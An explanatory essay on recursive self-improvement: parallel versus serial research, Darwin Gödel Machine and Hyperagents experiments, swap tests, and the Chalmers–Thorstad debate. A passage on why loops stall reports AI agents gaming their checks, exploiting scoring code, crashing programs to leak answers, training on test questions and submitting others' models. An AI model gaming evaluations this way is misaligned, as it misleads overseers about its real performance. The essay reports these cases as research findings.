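How much real research depends on order is an empirical question. Yudkowsky notes that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, although it could have done so at great expense. He takes this as evidence that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on current ones. If those discoveries had all been one step away in what he calls a "flat search space", twice as many researchers could have reached them in half the time. The inference is uncertain because, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out to him, Intel may also have been waiting for other people's discoveries.

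Computers can perform very long sequences of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that a conversation running nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 can perform about 100 trillion operations one after another in a day. Each operation is far simpler than a remark, but a fast AI could still get through a long line of reasoning very quickly.

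An AI that thinks faster might then have to wait for results from the physical world. Yudkowsky writes that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics, by contrast, hardly depends on instruments. He suggests looking at whether laboratories run at night. Many close so that their researchers can sleep, which implies that thinking limits them more than equipment does, whereas telescopes and particle accelerators run whenever they can.

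By that test, AI research has some of both problems, since researchers sleep while their training runs continue. Each training step needs the previous step's weights, so a company can't finish a run in a minute by giving every step its own chip. More chips can share the work within a step, but only up to a point. Trammell concludes that extra computing power lets a company run more experiments at once, but that making each one shorter requires better technology, such as faster chips. A wide search within each generation can therefore speed up a chain, but it doesn't remove the wait between generations.

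### Many minds, faster minds and better minds

A company with a model that can do research can run many copies of it. Whether the copies can replace a better or faster researcher depends on how well they divide the work. Doubling a factory's staff and machines can double its output, but Trammell points out that two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

Copies of one model are especially likely to have the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. In the worked example, if three-quarters of the variance in the candidates' gains is common to all of them, the best of 1,000 gains 1.6 instead of 3.2, about as much as the best of 12 independent candidates would gain.

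Yudkowsky's example of many minds against one is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played "the World" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions, which he admits weakens the evidence substantially. The crowd also could not copy its best player's skill to its other members, whereas AI systems could.

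He makes a similar claim about science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet in his judgment progress between 1970 and 2010 was no faster than between 1930 and 1970, so an extra decade seems worth much more than extra people. He acknowledges that this is an impression of many fields outside his own. The pattern could mean that discoveries have to come in order or that they are getting harder, and either would hold AI researchers back too. Yudkowsky thinks bureaucracy and other human failings are more likely to blame, in which case AI systems might avoid the problem.

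Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question through three imaginary companies with the same total computing power:

- NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work.
- SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and a week.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 employees, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years. It stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

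Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its year or less. If losing that much time and talent would slow progress so much, gaining as much should speed it up by about as much. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. The comparison already discounts extra staff heavily, since it counts the fiftyfold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 as worth about as much as the fivefold increase from 800 to 4,000, roughly a factor of three for each.

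The obvious objection is that losses and gains need not be symmetrical. A farm with a hundredth of its water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because AI research has already worked with very different amounts of computing power, more than ten million times as much in 2025 as in 2012. That shows that research can use more computing power, but not quite that it can use more or faster researchers.

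The example also changes the number, speed and quality of the researchers together, so it cannot show which matters most. It also deliberately leaves out the wait for training runs to finish. AutomatedCorp's staff experience 50 years, but its chips run for only one. A training run that needs five years on 50,000 chips would therefore fit the schedule only if 2.5 million chips could finish it in a tenth of a year.

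AI researchers could become better at working together. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows research to be split up and recombined, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, it never limits their progress. If it improves more slowly, an intelligence explosion could be slower, or automation might raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Since the agents can work on these tools themselves, the number of useful copies could depend on how good the current generation is. That would be another way for the designer to change along a chain.

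The agents of early 2026 sometimes coordinated parallel experiments badly. *ResearchGym (2026)* gave research agents a tool for launching several training runs at once. The agents spent their time repairing coordination failures and did worse than when they ran experiments one by one. In one trial, an agent started three runs, received empty logs, and scored zero.

Later in the year, Wang and colleagues had more success with groups. They gave agents running the same model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing computer-checked proofs. They compared the best of 100 agents working alone with the best of ten teams of ten agents that shared notes on a forum. The teams won on ten of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27 percent higher on average.

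On all four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, it scored lower than the best of the ten small teams. Agents in a team copy one another's successes, which helps until they all settle on the same solution. Separate teams keep some variety for the final selection. Putting a manager in charge also made results worse on the three tasks that the researchers report, because the workers had to wait for instructions and could not see each other's findings.

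Using more agents or more attempts can sometimes make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, Wang and colleagues' teams beat five agents running the stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable case in competition mathematics. The cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77 percent of the problems in one attempt and 87 percent when it wrote three answers and chose among them. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95 percent in one attempt, and cost less than DeepSeek did when it wrote three answers and chose among them.

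### Sequential and parallel computation in language models

Researchers can also compare depth and breadth within a single model's work on a problem. The model can write one long chain of reasoning, in which each step can use the steps before it, or several short chains written independently. Its weights stay the same either way, so these experiments test whether working in sequence matters but don't test for recursion.

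*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems require long chains of dependent steps, and uses Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so extra people would mostly wait. A shallow network can sometimes replace a deep one, but it may need to be exponentially wider. The general claim relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption in the theory of computation that some problems a computer can solve efficiently step by step have no efficient parallel solution. Even if it holds, many individual cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

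Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, give an example that is easier to check. Two separate paths each have 20 links, and all the links are listed in random order. Given one end of a path and the far ends of both, a solver must find which far end belongs to that path. Following the path one link at a time takes 19 lookups. They prove that any method that makes nine lookups or fewer is right exactly half the time. In their tests, taking a majority vote over many chains of reasoning that were too short was also ineffective.

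On practical tasks the difference is smaller. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested a model on 456 hard programming problems in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026). In the sequential version, the model wrote a program, criticized it and used the criticism to write a better one. In the parallel version, it wrote independent programs and chose the one it judged best. With about 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, the sequential version solved about 49 percent and the parallel version about 45 percent. The sequential version stopped improving at about 55 percent. Running 16 such sequences side by side raised the result to 61 percent but took 7.6 million tokens per problem.

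*Does Thinking More always Help? (2025)* reports the opposite result for smaller models on mathematics problems. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains of reasoning were about 22 percent more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept extending by telling the model to wait and think more. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' model received a specific criticism of its last attempt, while an instruction to keep thinking contains no new information. On tasks with many dependent steps, though, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* found that voting over parallel answers could not match step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens.

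Giving a single agent more time may add very little. On one of their tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent scored an average of 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes and worked for six hours each, also twelve hours in total, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent did in six hours. The worked example assumed that every generation would find as much to improve as the one before, but here a single agent found little more to improve after six hours.

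The weakness of trying many designs at once is that something has to choose among them. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among programs that five models had written, three for each problem. Choosing by running the programs on the problems' public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Asking the model that wrote the programs to choose gave only 376, partly because it sometimes failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. A company that tests 1,000 designs at once faces the same difficulty if it has no cheap and reliable way to tell which one will make the best designer.

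## Experiments that hold the improver fixed

In the example of the thousand tests, the total gain was larger when each winning design made the next changes a little bolder. Researchers can look for a similar effect in real software by running an improvement loop twice. In the first run, each improved agent makes the next improvements. In the second, the original agent makes all of them. Both runs use the same number of attempts, the same tests and the same rule for choosing which agents to build on. If both runs gain equally, the designer was effectively fixed in both. If the first run gains more, it may have improved the designer too.

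A run that updates its improver, the designer in the loop, may also beat a run with a fixed improver because of a lucky start. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that the two improvers soon stop working on the same agent. A run that finds a good tool early can stay ahead because of that tool, even if its later improvers are no better than the first. The paper recommends a swap test, which gives an early improver and a late one the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares what they produce. This is the software version of putting model 1 back in model 10's place. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap at several points in the run and find that the difference keeps growing.

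Chen and colleagues read 114 papers on self-improving systems, including 90 that describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six papers claim that the improver got better, and 23 of those report some relevant comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver given the same starting point and budget.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it drops the requirement that a program prove each change beneficial and tests the changes on programming problems instead.

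The starting agent is a small Python program around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then produces a child by writing that improvement into its own code. The child attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The archive keeps every working child, even if it scores worse than its parent.

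An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c),

where s is the share of tasks it solves and c is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.045 after ten. A childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks has a weight of 0.047, so by then the search is about as likely to try the weaker one.

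Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this system on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
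| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, about 60 percent of the full system's gains of 30 and 24. Always building on the current best agent reduced the gains by about as much as fixing the improver did, and removing the archive eliminated nearly all of them. The choice of which design to build on therefore mattered at least as much as whether the improver got better.

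The archive helped because some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for every later edit. The edits were fairly ordinary. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task and choose among them, and to take earlier attempts into account.

### What the improved editors did better

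Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at editing itself. Sakana AI's web page about the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, takes the results to show this, saying that higher scores on coding tasks mean the system "has also gotten better at improving itself".

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analyzed the project's public logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. On SWE-bench, the average edit raised the score by 1.1 points in the full run and lowered it by 0.7 points with the fixed improver. But the logs have usable data for only 39 edits in the full run and 24 with the fixed improver, and the changes vary so much that the 1.8-point difference is no larger than its standard error. A typical edit in the full run fixed about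 seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

The edits did not target the failures that prompted them, either. In 12 of 145 edits, the child solved the task that o1 had examined, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Three different failures early in the run led to the same proposal, a tool for changing a range of lines. These results count less against the edits because the instructions to o1 asked for improvements that were not specific to one task.

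This analysis of the logs is not a swap test, so it cannot separate an editor's skill from the difficulty of its task. A better agent usually edits better code, which has fewer easy problems left to fix. An editor that gains one point on that code may therefore be more skilled than one that gains one point on the starting code.

One clear difference is how often an attempt produced an agent that could still edit code. This happened in 51.3 percent of attempts in the full SWE-bench run, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every edit. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26. An editor that breaks its successors less often is a better designer, so this is some evidence of recursion. But the main effect is to supply more candidates of the same kind, which is a weak form of feedback. Self-editing did not guarantee this higher rate, because agents also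 edited themselves in the run without an archive, and only 32.5 percent of their attempts worked.

Rong He then simulated the runs, assuming that edits have no effect on average, with some raising scores and others lowering them by the amounts seen in the logs. Selection from the archive was enough to make scores rise. The best agent typically reached 51 percent in simulations of the full system, compared with 50 in the real run, and 44 percent with a fixed improver, compared with 39. The simulation's settings come from the same runs it reproduces, so it shows only that selection could be enough to explain the scores. Luck also had a large effect, with nine in ten simulated runs ending between 37 and 65 percent for the full system and between 31 and 59 for the fixed improver. The public logs contain only one SWE-bench run of each, too few to be sure how much of the 11-point gap between their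 real scores would recur.

### An improver applied to itself

An earlier experiment came closer to the programmer's idea of recursion. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short improver program that takes any other program, prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then had the improver design its own successor by running it on its own code, and each successor did the same in the next round.

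An improver's score was based on how well it improved solutions to a puzzle. The puzzle gives a program strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings correctly. Average scores rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at about 65 percent against 61, but only 12 percent of its runs improved the score by at least 3 percent.

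One of GPT-3.5's mistakes was to propose changing random pieces of text in a program. This does little harm to a short puzzle solution but can ruin the longer improver, which then designs the next version. The loop was equally recursive with all three models, and whether performance rose or fell depended on the model, which the loop never changed.

In a comparison close to a swap test, Zelikman and colleagues gave the original improver and one produced by GPT-4 the same starting solutions to five new problems. On a standard logic problem, the original raised the score from 0 to 21.2 percent, and the new one raised it to 75.1. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the two were nearly equal, at 20.6 and 22.1. The new improver was better at solving problems it had not been designed for, but this doesn't show that it was better at improving improvers. The researchers warned that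 an improver can get better at one without getting better at the other. They did not call the system full RSI, because the model stayed the same.

Later systems tried to select for the second ability directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are likely to be. An agent with a middling score can be worth building on if its descendants do well.

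### Agents that edit the way they make edits

Even in the full Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the step that tells an agent what to improve, and no agent could change it. The system also relied on its tasks needing the same skill as editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits by putting a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent into one editable program. The meta agent edits the whole program, including itself.

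On Polyglot, this gave about the same improvement as the older system. The researchers then tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing the scoring rules that train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds and reported the median score on new tasks:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
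| Meta agent can edit itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

With a fixed meta agent, about half of the gain in robot training remained, but none of the gain in paper decisions did. The second result is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, while random guessing would have been right half the time. The original meta agent apparently failed to fix even the format in at least three of its five runs. A version of the meta agent that people had adapted by hand did nearly as well as the self-editing one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

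Their most informative experiment is a swap test. They froze meta agents that had developed on the first two tasks and gave them 50 rounds to improve a basic attempt at a third task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. From the same starting point, the median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.620 with the developed ones. Transferring a developed task agent without its meta agent gave only 0.100. The meta agents had therefore become better at making improvements, and this ability carried over to a subject they had never worked on.

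The developed meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking results. One tool recorded scores across rounds and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes, for example that one version reviewed papers too harshly and that a later correction went too far and accepted 94 percent of them. Tracking results is useful in almost any project, which may be why these tools transferred.

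Here too the beginner's answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from knowing to fix that first. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of editing themselves, meta agents that started from a developed version reached 0.640 and those that started from the original reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience let the system reach roughly the same level sooner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that gains become harder near the top of the scale, and say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

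*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own search procedure while working on scientific and programming problems. In seven runs, nothing that the original procedure tried beat the starting program, so all progress came after the agent had revised the procedure. But the agent typically made its first revision after four attempts, and never later than the eighth, so the original procedure might have succeeded with more attempts. The long plateaus that ended after particular revisions are more suggestive. In one geometry problem, the best result did not improve for 35 attempts, until the agent began to base the computing time for each extension of an earlier solution on how much that solution had used. There was no second run that kept the old procedure, so it is unknown how long the plateau would have lasted without the revision.

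### Why the loops stall

The run with a fixed improver gained quickly at first and then leveled off, and the run without an archive never got above 23.3 percent in 80 rounds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a general reason why gains level off. If an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes and the quality of the result has an upper limit, its gains must eventually shrink. This argument does not apply if each change makes new changes possible, as when an agent writes a tool that lets it build further tools. Either case can occur with frozen weights, because an agent can extend its software without any change to the model.

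Gains also depend on the kind of failure. In experiments with small models that revised their own instructions, Rong He found that fixing one failure often did not improve results on unseen questions. The gains came mainly where many failures had one cause that the model could identify and repair, such as a wrong rule that the researcher had planted or a fault in how the agent used a tool. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online overview, cites a study of thousands of failed agent runs in which most failures had causes such as malformed commands and outdated assumptions, and the fewest came from the model's reasoning. Repairing a few shared causes like these can raise the score a lot. The remaining failures are more likely to have separate causes or to come from the frozen model itself.

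Some of the gain may not require self-modification. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting an agent's software did not consistently beat letting the original agent use more computation on each task, when both had the same budget and feedback. For example, if a self-modification loop changes an agent to try five times and keep the best answer, the improvement is real, but a person could have achieved it without the loop by allowing the original agent five tries.

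A loop's score can also keep rising after real progress has stopped, because the loop improves whatever its test measures. In STOP, one generated program scored over 1,000 percent accuracy by returning its answers in an unexpected shape that the scoring code miscounted. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that wrote a program to crash so that its error messages would reveal the correct answers. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

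A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers ranks the checks used in self-improvement loops by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. It finds that loops with stronger checks have shown more improvement. The pattern is plausible but rough because, as Chen and colleagues note, the survey classified papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts and ranked the checks qualitatively. Problems with reliable checks, such as programming and mathematics, may also be easier to improve on for other reasons.

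### The model underneath

In all the experiments with a fixed improver, the language model stayed the same. Only its scaffold improved, over at most a few hundred rounds and on tasks that a computer could score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training programs, but left that for later because training a model costs so much. Their SWE-bench run took about two weeks even without any model training.

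A scaffold improved around one model does not always help a new model. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run had developed around a different model, o3-mini. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 36.8 percent, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6 percent. A company that replaced its model every few months might therefore keep most of the improvements from such a loop, or almost none of them.

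Other experiments do let agents change how a model is trained. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Karpathy's *Autoresearch* tried about 700 changes to a training program and kept 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11 percent. But the small model it trained never proposed changes itself, so the designer was fixed. In the benchmark PostTrainBench, agents try to turn a partly trained model into a useful one. On average, they did far worse than human developers, and some trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already finished.

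To run the full comparison, a company would have to build two chains of models from the same model 1. In one, each new model would help design the next. In the other, model 1 would help design every model. Both chains would have the same staff, chips and data. By model 10, the company would have paid for 18 training projects instead of nine. It would be much cheaper to give model 1 and model 9 the same training program to improve, and test their changes on small models. The company would then have to find out whether the better changes still helped at full size.

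## Whether a recursive chain must accelerate

Suppose the company built both chains and the one with the changing designer pulled ahead. This would show that the newer models are better than model 1 at the same design job, but the company still wouldn't know whether its progress was speeding up. Progress speeds up only if each generation gains more than the one before, and a better designer may not produce a larger gain if the job has become harder.

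A small calculation keeps the two questions apart. Let each gain equal the designer's skill divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, with a first gain of 10 points. The newest model's skill rises by 20 percent a generation in all three cases, and only the growth in difficulty differs:

| Growth in difficulty per generation | Gains if the newest model designs | Gains if model 1 keeps designing |
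|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 10, 8.6, 7.3, 6.3, 5.4 | 10, 7.1, 5.1, 3.6, 2.6 |
| 20 percent | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 8.3, 6.9, 5.8, 4.8 |
| 10 percent | 10, 10.9, 11.9, 13.0, 14.2 | 10, 9.1, 8.3, 7.5, 6.8 |

In the fifth round of each case, the newest model gains about twice as much as model 1 would. By that test the three chains are equally recursive, but one slows down, one keeps a steady pace and one speeds up. The slowing chain would never gain more than 70 points in total.

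"Speeding up" can also refer to either absolute growth, measured in points, or relative growth, measured in percentages. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) draws this distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If the chain with growing gains starts at an ability of 100, its first gain is 10 percent and its fifth is 9.7 percent, so its gains grow in points but shrink as percentages. Steady exponential growth, which has a constant percentage gain, accelerates only in the absolute sense.

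### Chalmers's argument from a chain

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out this argument in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

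1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. For the arrival of AI, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. For the move to AI+, he argues that people can usually improve the method behind a new program soon after the program first works.

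The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on a chain. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
- Whenever the chain has reached AIₙ, that system will, absent defeaters, create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
- If the chain continues without end, it eventually reaches AI++.

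The claim that every system can create such a successor rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₀ designed AI₁. If AI₁'s design ability has grown in proportion to its intelligence, it can design a system that exceeds AI₁ by δ, and so on up the chain.

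Chalmers answers the objection that many small steps need not add up to a large distance by saying that we can treat δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the chain reaches that multiple in 49 generations.

This argument requires only a constant ratio, so the percentage gains need not grow. It mainly concerns how far the chain goes. To argue that the chain gets there quickly, Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. He treats a "speed explosion" separately, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

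Chalmers himself suggests how the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each system would still be more intelligent than its creator, but none would exceed the starting level by more than about 21 percent.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit, so the argument is unsound. Chalmers later replied to his commentators that he had defined the chain so that every step is at least δ. Shrinking gains are therefore a reason to doubt that each system can create such a successor, not a flaw in the logic. He was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the whole case may depend on it.

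The same reply includes a parody that a teacher suggested at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The most likely flaw in this argument is that a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. AI design may differ from teaching in this respect, but the form of the argument doesn't show that it does.

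### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that machines could have general intelligence and approach the human level, but he doubts that the predicted growth would follow.

Thorstad directly criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could invent a computer while the average person would invent nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. A skeptic can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later.

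He also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing's lead over the average person was small.

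Thorstad gives five more general reasons for doubt:

- Growth that stays this fast over such a long range is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
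- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from past growth. A model published in 1960 fitted the world's population growth up to then and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed.

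Several of these points are mainly objections to growth that continues for a very long time or heads toward infinity, which Chalmers's argument doesn't require. He suggests restricting the argument to one class of systems, one value of δ and fewer than, say, 100 generations. Transistors must eventually stop shrinking because of the size of an atom, but we can't infer from that whether a chain of models will stop before its 49th generation.

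Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires only some ability, such as skill at programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. This removes the ambiguity but makes the Turing example useless as evidence. The swap test in *Hyperagents*, which the experienced meta agents won, is more relevant, but it is also a local result.

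Even with bottlenecks, research that runs ten times as fast would be a dramatic change, and a capable designer could work on the slowest part. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods instead of extending one method forever. He adds that speed and numbers alone might nearly suffice, since a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us even if its algorithms were close to the best possible.

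The objection that ideas become harder to find is more serious. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at much the same rate because the industry put far more labor and money into research. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and he is right that problems don't become easier because an AI is working on them. But he defines falling productivity as less progress from a fixed amount of research, and in a chain of models the amount and quality of research may grow with every generation. Whether the chain speeds up depends on whether research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

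Thorstad therefore shows that nobody has established the proportionality thesis over dozens of generations. He does not show that it is false.

### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky thought the effects of improved research and increasing difficulty would rarely balance. In his 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", he wrote that a complicated chain of improvements that feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up", because steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

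The equation dy/dt = y^r, where a larger r means stronger returns, shows why he might think so. If y starts at 1, it grows as follows:

| r | y at t = 2 | y at t = 5 | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |

Only an r of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any larger r makes y infinite within a finite time. This is the narrow gap that Yudkowsky had in mind. When r is below 1, y still keeps growing. With an r of 0.5, it grows with the square of time, so it speeds up in absolute terms. When r is close to 1, the curves take a while to separate. At t = 2, the values 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3 would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements, although only one of these processes becomes infinite within a finite time.

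Goetz, a commenter, called this Yudkowsky's most important and controversial claim and asked for more support. Goetz wrote that the intuition is convincing only if the whole process contains no negative feedback, and that this seems unlikely. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns, and thought history had nearly ruled out the kind of diminishing returns that would be needed. His own example was bureaucracy, which expands in good times and holds back economic growth. He thought an AI would have no such problem, and asked why it wouldn't get rid of any mechanism that slowed it down.

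Some obstacles are hard to remove. A population with limited food grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off, a pattern that neither of Yudkowsky's two outcomes describes well. An AI might also have to wait for a process that it can shorten only so far, such as a training run. The equation in the table leaves out waiting because it assumes that every tiny gain immediately helps with the next one.

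### Putting generations into time

In a chain of models, an improvement to model 5 does nothing for the design of model 6 until model 5 exists. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published in August, Ord argues that the right starting point is therefore the difference equation

x(n+1) = x(n) + f(x(n)),

which moves in whole generations. This changes the mathematics a great deal. Suppose the gain is the square of the current ability, so that f(x) = x². If ability grew continuously from 1 according to dx/dt = x², it would be infinite at t = 1. In whole steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. These numbers soon become enormous, but each is a finite number plus a finite gain, so no generation is ever infinitely able. This is true for any f.

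Ord then adds a second sequence for time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, meaning how long that trip around the loop takes. The nth round then ends at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. His theorem states that ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times, added up forever, have a finite total.
- Ability grows without bound as the number of generations increases.

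Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave ability finite. If ability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that ceiling. Meeting one condition, however easily, therefore can't make up for failing the other. If both conditions hold, the chain passes every finite level of ability within the finite total of its generation times.

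Suppose every round takes a year and the gains follow the squaring rule. Ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two and more than three million after five. It is still finite on every future date, because only 100 rounds fit into a century.

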